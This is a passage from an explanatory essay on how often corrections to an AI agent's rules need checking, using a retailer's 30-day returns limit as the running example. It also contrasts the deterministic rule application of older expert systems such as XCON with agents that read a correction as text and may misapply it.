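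Some checks also take more work than others. Shekelle and colleagues screened nearly 7,000 titles and abstracts to assess 17 guidelines. The retailer may need only a minute to open the current policy and read one number. A three-year interval that makes sense for a medical guideline would therefore be far too long for a returns limit. A correction based on judgement, such as when to offer an angry customer a voucher, would take more work to check because no single document contains the answer.

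Older systems also applied their rules more predictably. When the conditions of an XCON rule or a ripple-down rule hold, the program follows it the same way each time. An agent reads a correction as text and may ignore it or wrongly apply it to a similar case. Attaching the 30-day rule as an exception would limit its scope only if ordinary software determined when the exception applied. If the agent determined this, the retailer would also have to check how the agent used the rule, even while the rule was still correct.
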